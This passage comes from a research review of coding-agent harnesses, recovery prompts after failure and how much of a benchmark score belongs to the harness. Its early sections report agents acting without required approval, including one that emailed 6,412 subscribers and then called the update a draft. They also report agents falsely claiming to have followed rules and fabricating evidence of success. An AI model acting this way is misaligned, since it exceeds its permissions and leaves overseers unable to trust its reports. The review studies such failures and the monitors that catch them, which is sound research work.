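An easy way to stop would also make it easier for some models to submit too early. As a compromise, the script could respond to the first "blocked" report by asking what permitted work remains, and accept the second. The marker-only result suggests that an extra turn without pressure to finish would add few violations. But the agents in that condition also did hardly any more work, so a neutral question might not get an agent that quits early to do more. Lee and colleagues didn't test telling the agent both to keep going and that a rule is a good reason to stop.

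The script should not rely on the agent's report alone, either. In the judged sample, the agent falsely claimed to have followed the rules in 60 of the 178 final reports after a violation, and disclosed the violation in only 67. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. Checking the publishing system's log would have shown that the update had gone out.

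## Can prompts after a failure put the agent back on track?

An agent can fail without its process crashing, for example by misreading an error message or settling on a wrong theory and then working toward a result that can't pass. The recovery supervisor helps little here, because a restarted agent may find the same wrong idea in its notes. Some controllers and harnesses therefore send the agent a message about the failure. These messages often stop the visible misbehaviour. But in a direct comparison, asking an agent to reconsider rescued hardly any more runs than letting it continue. A plan from a much stronger model rescued about a third.

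### How a failed run unfolds

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how such runs go wrong. They collected runs of seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench. They kept the 89 tasks that all 21 model-harness combinations had covered and dropped 75 broken runs. That left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people independently checked the runs and decided the final labels.

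The annotators marked three moments in every failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never managed a correct repair. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

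In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. A controller that waits for an error message would have intervened 21 steps after the mistake.

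Agents rarely stopped once a run had locked in. The table shows what they mainly did with their remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
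| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents made up evidence of success in 26 percent of failed runs, including runs where this was not the main behaviour. In 84 percent of cases they began doing so at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to a failure rather than its cause. If a controller asks such an agent whether it has finished, the agent may well wrongly say yes.

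The causes of the decisive errors give some reason to think a prompt could help. In 57.9 percent of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common error of this kind was acting on an unchecked assumption. In another 32.8 percent, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, which a prompt to look again is unlikely to supply. Most of the remaining failures came from obstacles in the environment.

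In 71 percent of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one in 92 percent of successful runs and only 37 percent of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should stop and revise their approach when such signals appear. Part of the gap, however, comes from counting only responses before lock-in in failed runs, which came by about step 12 in half of them, while counting responses through the end of successful runs.

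### Prompts after a lost game

When an agent loses a level in ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov's July controller sends the agent a failure-analysis prompt with instructions to use the loss to improve its world model, look at the last step and any visual clues, and consider whether a simple explanation might hold across levels.

The games are deterministic, so after a loss the agent knows that this exact sequence of moves loses. The prompt only directs the agent's attention to what it has just seen and adds no facts about the game. All four variants in the July study received this prompt, so the study can't show the prompt's effect. Scripted RESET raised scores in the October study without any request to analyse the failure, so a pause after a loss may be useful in itself.

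A follow-up version of the verification variant adds a stronger prompt for agents that keep losing. The agent receives it at a reset after more than 50 further actions on the level. On level 1, the prompt includes a hint that the agent may be missing a simple visual cue. On later levels, it includes a question about what the world model may lack. In both cases, the agent must review its earlier attempts, look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan.

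Rodionov added this prompt after seeing agents stick to a false theory for a long time (tunnel vision). With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the score rose from 74.78 to 82.01 RHAE, and the number of unsolved levels fell from 12 to 9. However, the new version also had a faster game client, and Rodionov did not test the two changes separately.

Chance could also explain much of the rise. With one run per game, the gain of 7.2 points has a standard error of about 4.8. A single game contributed 3.1 of those points. The earlier version scored only 4.76 on it because of tunnel vision, while the new version scored 82.49. That may be a real success for the prompt, but the earlier version did better on the same game in other settings, so a second attempt would probably have scored higher even without the prompt.

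### Advice for specific errors

When a command fails in ordinary programming, the error message often shows the kind of problem, so the harness can match its advice to the error. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, does this. If a tool call fails and the model then replies without making another, the harness sorts the error into one of six types: a permission error, a missing file, a failed edit, a syntax error, a rate limit or a timeout. It then fills in a template for that type and adds it to the conversation just before the next model call.

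Suppose the agent tries to replace a line in a file, but an earlier command reformatted the file and the line no longer matches. The raw error shows only that the edit failed. The template adds that the file has changed since the agent last read it, and includes an instruction to reread it and try the edit again. The developer wrote this advice in advance using knowledge about editing files, so it gives the agent more than a request to think harder would.

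The harness sends at most three of these nudges for one series of errors, then lets the agent continue despite the failure or ask the user for help. According to Bui, an early version sent the same "try again" message for every error, and recovery improved substantially once the advice became specific. Bui draws this from experience building the system and does not present it as a controlled comparison. The limits also came from experience. Without them, some reminders fired at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

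Bui argues that reminders work because models pay less attention to their opening instructions as a conversation grows. Agents told to run tests after every edit did so at first but had often stopped after 15 or more tool calls. A reminder repeats the rule at the end of the conversation, where it has more influence. In this situation, a prompt can restore the agent's earlier behavior, which is a weaker claim than saying it can correct a wrong diagnosis.

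OpenDev also has a response the model can't ignore. If the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times within its last 20 calls, the harness adds a warning and skips the call. If the agent repeats the call anyway, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

### Course corrections for deployed agents

Meta has tested prompts of this kind on a much larger scale. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors coding agents used by thousands of the company's developers. A classifier found misbehaviour in about 29 percent of 42,920 sampled runs. It covered three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use tools correctly.

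In Wink, a language model reads the run at regular intervals and writes the advice while the agent keeps working. If this model finds a problem, the harness adds the advice to the conversation without showing it to the user. In one case, an agent kept running tests with the wrong command, and the advice was to run a setup script first.

A second language model read the 15 steps after each intervention and counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.93 percent of the 5,194 runs with one intervention and 79.07 percent of the 5,360 runs with several. The drop was largest for loops, from 94.29 to 73.78 percent.

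These figures don't show how many tasks the agents completed. An agent that stops rereading a file and starts editing the wrong function can count as recovered. The rates also lack a comparison group, and some of these agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the agent had corrected itself before the advice arrived.

Wink's two comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one, Wink checked every run but sent advice in only about half of them. It detected misbehaviour in 15.14 percent of checks with advice and 18.61 percent without. The other was a 15-day trial that split live traffic evenly between agents with and without Wink. Wink reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29 to 5.07 percent, tokens per session by 5.3 percent and engineer interventions by 4.2 percent. These averages include many sessions where nothing went wrong, so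 the effect on troubled sessions was probably larger. Even so, a recovery rate of 90 percent overstates what the advice achieved.

Four members of the team also read a sample of runs and sorted the failed recoveries by cause:

- The agent ignored the advice (37 percent).
- It ended the task too early (22 percent).
- The editor or another tool malfunctioned (19 percent).
- It faced a merge conflict that was hard to resolve (11 percent).
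- It misjudged its own state (11 percent).

Better wording might reduce the share of agents that ignore advice, but it won't repair a broken tool. The largest group of successful recoveries (39 percent) involved agents breaking out of a loop. A short prompt has a good chance of working there because the agent only has to do something different, which is easier than choosing the right thing to do.

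### Stall reminders and a crowded context window

An agent may also repeat itself or stop early because its context window is filling up. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a treatment for both problems in a harness called Yuj. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, once with the treatment and once without. Each attempt had a context window of 20,480 tokens and a time limit of 480 seconds.

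In the control condition, the conversation grew until it filled the window, and the run then ended even if the patch was incomplete. The treatment changed three things:

- Once the prompt filled half the window, the harness shortened older tool output, keeping the beginning and end of each result. The newest four results stayed complete.
- A detector looked for stalls, such as repeated failing commands or repeated reading without an edit. When it found one, the harness told the model to change its approach.
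- Safeguards corrected or blocked a few predictable command mistakes.

The agent completely solved 43 tasks with the control and 72 with the treatment. It solved 34 tasks only with the treatment and five only with the control. The average share of required failing tests fixed by its patches rose from 28 to 49 percent.

Most of this gain probably came from the extra room in the context window. The harness shortened old output in 140 of the 169 treated runs but sent stall reminders in only 31, so at least three of the 34 additional solutions must have come without a reminder, and the number is probably much higher. The treated agents also took about twice as many model turns (6,517 against 3,280), because the control runs often stopped when the window was full.

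With a window of 262,144 tokens, running out of room was hardly a problem, and the advantage disappeared. The treatment solved 101 tasks and the control 102. The treatment still included stall reminders, so this result gives no sign that they help when the agent has enough room. A small benefit is still possible, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from -5.9 to +4.7 percentage points.

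An earlier version of the treatment produced a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. With a 49,152-token window, the agent solved 31 of 316 tasks without the treatment and 72 with it. With a wide window, it solved 101 without the treatment and 99 with it. The stall reminders fired in 153 of the treated runs with the small window, so they may have contributed more here. Lewis never ran the treatment without the reminders, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from them on either benchmark.

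### Another look or a new idea?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result doesn't settle whether current agents can correct themselves.

A newer test comes from Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by two small coding models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral-Small. They restored each run to the last recorded reasoning step before the agent's first request to edit the project's source code. From there, the same agent continued with its old conversation, its files and its remaining budget. The only difference was the message it received:

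- No message at all.
- A request to reconsider, which pointed to the last reasoning step as a possible cause of the failure.
- A repair plan from a separate model, which had read the task and the conversation so far but could not open files or run commands.

The table shows how many failed runs ended in a correct patch.

| Message | Qwen3-Coder | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 223 (4.0%) | 14 of 174 (8.0%) |
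| Request to reconsider | 13 of 223 (5.8%) | 17 of 174 (9.8%) |
| Plan from the agent's own model | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 20 of 174 (11.5%) |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 of 223 (9.9%) | 12 of 174 (6.9%) |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 of 223 (13.9%) | 29 of 174 (16.7%) |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 of 223 (35.4%) | 53 of 174 (30.5%) |

Across both models, asking the agent to reconsider rescued seven more runs, out of 397, than saying nothing, a difference small enough to be chance. A separate planning call to the agent's own model did little better, so the benefit of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans came from their content rather than the extra planning step.

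This is evidence against the claim that a prompt restores ability the agent already had. If the agents had known the right repair and only needed prompting, asking them to reconsider should have rescued many more runs. But both models are small, and Patel and colleagues didn't test whether a leading model gains more from the same request.

Another of their experiments supports a narrower version of the claim. They took the reasoning from a successful run of a task and inserted it into a failed run of the same task. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 64 of 97 pairs of runs. The inserted reasoning came from other runs by the coding agents, not from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could often make the repair once they had the right idea, but they didn't find that idea by rereading their own work. The researchers knew which runs had succeeded, but a controller would not.

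So it matters what a prompt gives the agent. A test result gives it a new fact, and a plan or an error-specific template gives it an idea or some know-how. A request to look again gives it none of these, though it can remind the agent of a forgotten instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, wrote its plans without new test results, using only the task and the record of what the agent had already seen. In about a third of the failures, that was enough to point the agent to a working repair. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents often have the information they need but misuse it.

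Another explanation is that the planner may have seen these issues and their fixes in training, since both are public. Patel and colleagues checked that nothing in the agents' environment revealed the fixes, but they can't rule out earlier exposure. Such exposure would make the plans look more useful than they would be for a new bug.

None of these studies isolates the effect of new test results, for example by sending some agents a request to reconsider and others the same request with a fresh test result. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the beginning of a run and judge whether it had already locked in. The model caught 18.2 percent of locked-in runs when given only the task's name and 28.8 percent when given the task's main requirements. When the error was a neglected requirement, the rate rose from 3 to 22 percent. A prompt that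 restates the relevant requirement might therefore work better than a general request to check for mistakes, but this experiment tested an outside observer, not the agent itself.

### How late can help arrive?

Patel and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's plans to compare four points for intervening in the same failed Qwen3-Coder runs. Of the 161 runs they could restore and grade at all four points, a plan rescued 43 when it came after 20 percent of the agent's actions, 56 at the last reasoning step before the first source-code edit, 50 immediately before that edit, and 50 after 90 percent of the actions. None of the differences from the best point was statistically significant. An early plan may do worse because the planner has less of the agent's investigation to work from.

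The early lock-in that Zhao and colleagues found means that agents didn't recover by themselves, but help might still have rescued some of them. In Patel and colleagues' study, an agent had usually edited the code and was close to failing after 90 percent of its actions, yet a good plan at that point still rescued almost a third of the runs. The two studies used different tasks, though, and an agent can undo a bad code edit more easily than it can restore a deleted database. Patel and colleagues also gave the agents the same number of new steps at every point, whereas a live controller that steps in near the end may have little of its budget left.

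The mistaken conversation also did little to hinder recovery. When Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol's plans to fresh agents working from the original repository, 81 of the 223 runs succeeded, compared with 79 when the old agents continued. Restarting used 22 percent more coding-agent tokens.

A live controller must also act before the outcome of a run is known. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported lock-in, it was right 82 percent of the time, but it missed most locked-in runs and flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before lock-in. *PAUSE* avoids having to predict failure by sending a plan in every run that reaches a source-code edit. In the SWE-agent harness, this raised the number of tasks that Qwen3-Coder solved from 251 to 325 out of 500.

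Patel and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives that also used GPT-5.6 Sol. A system that gave advice only after simple rules had detected trouble solved 309 tasks at about the same planning cost. One that repeatedly reviewed the run solved 338, but its planning cost $232, compared with $26 for the single plan. Neither system's number of solved tasks differed significantly from the single plan's.

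When every run receives advice, bad advice can make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Patel and colleagues restored 178 runs that had originally succeeded and let the agents continue from the same kind of checkpoint. Ten failed without a message, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Over all 500 tasks, the weaker model's plans broke more runs than they rescued, and the number of solved tasks fell from 228 to 217.

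## How much of a benchmark score belongs to the harness?

A continuation prompt or a restart rule is only a small part of a harness. Leaderboards usually give one score for the model and the whole harness together. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by analysing leaderboard submissions and by running one model in several harnesses. On average, the choice of model affects the score much more than the choice of harness, but the wrong harness can cut a strong model's score almost in half.

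### A method borrowed from exams

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for scoring exams. It uses the record of who answered which question correctly to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied it to coding agents. Each run that a team submits to a leaderboard counts as a test-taker, and each task as a question. Bulut then splits the run's ability into three parts:

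$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_m + \gamma_h + \delta_{mh} - b_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the run solves task $j$. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when $p$ is 50 percent and positive when $p$ is higher. The model effect is $\mu_m$, the harness effect is $\gamma_h$, and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the task. The pair effect $\delta_{mh}$ is the part of this combination's ability that the model and harness effects don't explain. All three effects are centred on zero, so a harness with an effect of 0.4 is 0.4 log-odds better than the average harness.

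Suppose a model has an effect of 1.0 and its harness an effect of 0.4, but the two work slightly worse together than those effects predict, which gives a pair effect of -0.2. The agent's ability is then 1.2. On a task with difficulty 0.5, the log-odds of success are 0.7, which is a 67 percent chance. Now move the model to a harness with an effect of -0.4 and a pair effect of zero. The ability falls to 0.6 and the chance of success to 52 percent. On an easy task with difficulty -2.5, the same move lowers the chance only from 98 to 96 percent. So the same change of harness can move the success rate by many percentage points or hardly any, depending on how hard the tasks are for that model.

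The fit assumes that each type of effect follows a normal distribution and estimates its variance. Each type's share is its variance divided by the sum of the three variances. These shares describe differences in ability between runs, so a model share of 53 percent doesn't mean that the model earned 53 of every 100 points.

### The split on two leaderboards

Bulut analysed public runs of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Rodionov's October study used a later version of Terminal-Bench. The table gives the shares, with bootstrap intervals where Bulut reports them.

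| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is hard to trust because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of its 65 harnesses ran only one model. When a run has an ability of 1.5 and its model and harness appear nowhere else, the result could come from a strong model in an average harness or an average model in a strong harness. The run provides no evidence for choosing between them, so the fit divides the 1.5 in the overall proportions, with about 0.80 for the model, 0.57 for the harness and 0.14 for the pair.

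To get a fairer split, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness ran only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 10 models and 10 harnesses. The model's share rose to 81 percent, but with so few runs the harness's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. A significance test on these runs did not rule out a harness effect of zero ($p$ = 0.11).

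The Terminal-Bench figures are firmer. More than half of the models there appear in several harnesses, and most runs attempted each task five times. Bulut also estimated the model effects after excluding all runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. Across 25 models, these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2.

Even so, none of these shares comes from an experiment. Teams choose a model and a harness together, put more work into some combinations than others, and decide which results to submit. Bad data can also distort the split. In two SWE-bench files, the task results contradicted the reported score, and one marked every task as failed although the run's reported score was 69.6 percent. Including both files would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

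### Why the shares depend on who entered

The harness share fell from 38 to 14 percent between the first two rows of the table, mainly because the variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11. The variance between harnesses fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the variance between models had stayed at 1.66, the harness share among the crossed runs would have been 30 percent.

A leaderboard that mixes old and new models will therefore produce a large model share. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4 to 79.2 percent. Someone choosing between this year's leading models faces a much narrower range. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between two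 harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using models that differed far more: model effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as harness effects. The two results can both be right because they depend on which models were compared.

Similarly, including an unusual harness makes harnesses look more important. For example, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimated abilities for 72 harnesses. The lowest, a retrieval-based system called RAG, had an ability of -2.95, while the next lowest had -1.13.

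Each factor's share also depends on what the total variance includes. Bulut leaves out task difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes task difficulty and differences between benchmarks, which together account for well over half of the variance. In that total, the pairing of model and harness accounts for only about 1 percent.

### Do the two effects simply add?

If there were no pair effects, a better harness would help every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Developers could then pick the best harness once and keep it whenever they changed models.

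Ge and colleagues build on this assumption by treating an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a harness ability, with no term for the particular pairing. They report that the sum works well on combinations left out of the fit, although the fit had seen each model and harness separately. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. The sum scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.949 and 0.935 for a fit that had seen all the results.

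However, this measure is not sensitive to how the two abilities combine. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, and then with the smaller. Both versions scored 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum. These formulas describe very different relationships, so a measure that barely distinguishes them is unlikely to detect a modest pair effect. Bulut's analysis suggests this is because most of the success in predicting individual results comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

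Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested directly whether the gap between two harnesses changes with the model. EPAM's agent solved 95 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks than SWE-agent did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. This 44-task change in the gap is the interaction between harness and model. They found a significant interaction in six of nine tests, and in two cases the order of the harnesses reversed. For example, Agentless did better than EPAM's agent with GPT-4o but worse with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

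These tests account for chance in the choice of benchmark tasks but not for differences between repeated runs, which is a serious gap in the Agentless example. Together, the figures from Bulut and from Liu and colleagues imply that EPAM's agent led by only 2 or 3 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three submissions of that agent with that model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a spread of 23 percentage points. The two harnesses may well suit different models, but the evidence that their ranking really reverses is weak.

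Liu and colleagues also found that a purely additive formula explained 98.9 percent of the variation in scores across 20 combinations of harness and model. This supports Ge and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to, because with 10 harnesses and 7 models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 95 percent.

Bulut's result falls between the two positions. On both benchmarks, leaving out the effect specific to each model-harness pair made the fit significantly worse, so the model and harness effects don't simply add. But the pair effects are usually small, and the sum of the separate effects still predicts new combinations fairly well. When the model and the harness each appeared in the data but not together, the predicted score was off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging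 the same model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the harness added little.

Part of the pair effect may not be interaction, because, as Bulut notes, it also contains random variation between runs and anything the leaderboard's labels hide, such as a newer harness version, different prompts or more attempts. If a team added a scripted controller without renaming its harness, part of the controller's contribution would also be counted in the pair effect.

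### The same model in several harnesses

Running the same models in different harnesses under controlled conditions avoids the problem of who submitted what. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task once in each harness, with the same task instructions, the same time limit and most of the system prompt unchanged.

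| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference between harnesses in tasks solved with the same model was 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 18 points. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The harnesses took similar numbers of turns, so Vats and Golev attribute the difference in tokens mainly to how much text each turn involves, and possibly to how each harness counts tokens.

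The token counts deserve more suspicion than they get. Goose's total with Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That is very low for a harness that resends the conversation on every turn. If Goose's count leaves out some of the repeated input, the true difference in cost is less than 40-fold, perhaps much less.

With one run per combination, we also can't tell whether the 8 points came from the harness or from chance. To separate the two, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared each change of harness with a rerun of the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 447 other tasks. On the hard tasks, changing the harness changed a median of 13 percent of task outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness.

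No harness was best for every model. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average (90 percent interval from -0.9 to +1.2), even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and Claude Code adds many tools and a long system prompt. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

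But two combinations stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Liu and Han link this to OpenCode not asking the model to continue responses that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, over two runs each. Its lead was only 1.8 points on the larger set, so the larger gap may be specific to hard tasks or partly luck.

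Other comparisons also disagree about how much changing the harness can affect results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks and found the same ranking in all three harness settings. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. On the scientific problems of *DeltaScience* (2026), moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.7 to 15.4. Two comparisons between HY4 and another model in the same harness showed gaps of only 5.1 and 6.0 points.

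### A 44-point difference on CORE-Bench

The largest effect is on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models in several harnesses on a corrected 39-task version. The harnesses included CORE-Agent, which is the benchmark's own, and those of the model vendors, which are Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models.

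| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI, both at medium reasoning effort. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the harness isn't simply bad. Some other comparisons in the table are harder to interpret because the reasoning settings differ; for instance, GPT-5.4 ran at high effort in OpenCode.

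Judging from the logs, the harness appears to have changed how GPT-5.4 found its answers. The model read them from an image of a figure in 56 percent of runs in CORE-Agent but only 1 percent in Codex CLI, where it mostly used the program's output. Reading a figure worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but agents that did so because they had given up on the code were right only about half the time. Across all models, agents in CORE-Agent were also quicker to abandon the original code and write their own version. That approach succeeded 68 percent of the time, while repairing the specific fault succeeded 95 percent of the time.

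Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. Some of the difference is probably ordinary variation, given how many outcomes changed when Liu and Han ran the same agent again.

### Changing one component at a time

Comparing complete products doesn't show which part of the harness made the difference. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a single harness and varied three of its parts:

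- Context management shortens or summarises old material when the conversation gets long. Without it, a run that fills the context window ends.
- Planning has the model write a task plan and keep it up to date, and the harness shows it the plan on every turn.
- Predefined tools let the model read, search and edit files through dedicated commands. Without them, it has to do everything through the command line.

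The experiments covered four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in 176 settings altogether. The table shows how many percentage points each part added to the success rate. The context management columns are averages over four strategies, and the last three columns use a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Context management, 32,000-token window (SWE-bench) | Context management, 128,000-token window (SWE-bench) | Planning (SWE-bench) | Predefined tools (SWE-bench) | Predefined tools (Terminal-Bench) |
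|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +12.2 | +0.2 | +11.6 | +15.0 | +10.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +30.4 | +4.2 | -2.6 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | +48.4 | +6.3 | -2.0 | -3.6 | -5.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | +51.8 | +0.3 | -0.4 | +23.2 | -6.7 |

A component's value could depend heavily on the setting. Context management added an average of 35.7 points with the small context window and 2.7 with the large one. Similarly, Lewis's treatment in the Yuj harness helped only when the window was small. With the small window and no context management, the largest Nemotron solved 6.4 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the smallest solved 9.4 percent, so a leaderboard that used only that setting would rank the two models in the wrong order.

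Predefined tools raised Mistral's score on SWE-bench by 23.2 points. They seemed to lower its score on Terminal-Bench by 6.7 points, but that is a difference of only six tasks and isn't statistically significant. Even with all tools available, Mistral did 72 percent of its work on Terminal-Bench through the command line, compared with 40 percent on SWE-bench. When it had only the command line on SWE-bench, it ended a third of its runs without editing a file.

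In 66 percent of its Terminal-Bench runs without predefined tools, the smallest Nemotron called tools that the harness didn't offer, which ended the run. These failures came from a mismatch between the model's training and the interface, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the tasks.

Some components mainly changed the cost. For the largest Nemotron and for Mistral, planning hardly affected the success rate on SWE-bench but made runs about 30 percent cheaper, largely because the agents did less checking after editing the code. The first column of the table shows one component that the stronger models depended on more, but this doesn't settle whether stronger models depend less on a harness in general.

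### How a small share can hide a large effect

Harnesses account for 14 percent of the variance or less, even though a single change of harness can lower a model's score by 44 points. This is partly because variance is calculated from squared differences. Among the crossed SWE-bench runs, the model's share of the variance is about six times the harness's, but the typical model effect is only about two and a half times as large as the typical harness effect. A harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 72 percent, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to 91 percent.

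Averaging hides rare failures even more. GPT-5.4's drop on CORE-Bench is about 2.9 on the log-odds scale, if all tasks are treated as equally hard. If one combination on a leaderboard of 100 runs fell 2.9 below what its model and harness would predict, and the other 99 fit the prediction exactly, the pair variance would be about 2.9²/100, or 0.08. With the model and harness variances from Terminal-Bench, that is a share of only 3 percent, even though the team using that combination would lose nearly half its score.

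The average share is therefore a poor guide for a developer with one particular model and harness. Bulut recommends testing a model in the harness that will run it, which need not require the full benchmark. When Bulut chose tasks one at a time to match the agent's estimated ability, 25 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks were enough to estimate a run's full score to within 3.2 points on average. That is precise enough to catch a failure like GPT-5.4's in CORE-Agent, but not to detect most of the gains reported for individual controller prompts.

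## What experiment would isolate the controller's effect?

Suppose a developer adds a continuation prompt to a coding agent and the benchmark score rises by three points. The prompt may have caused the rise, but so could extra computation, a lucky run or a newer version of the agent's software. The developer may also have repeated runs that crashed, tuned the prompt on the test tasks, or left the agent a way to look up answers. The experiment has to rule out each of these alternatives in a different way.

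### Chance

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They tested three open-weight models with two simple harnesses and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

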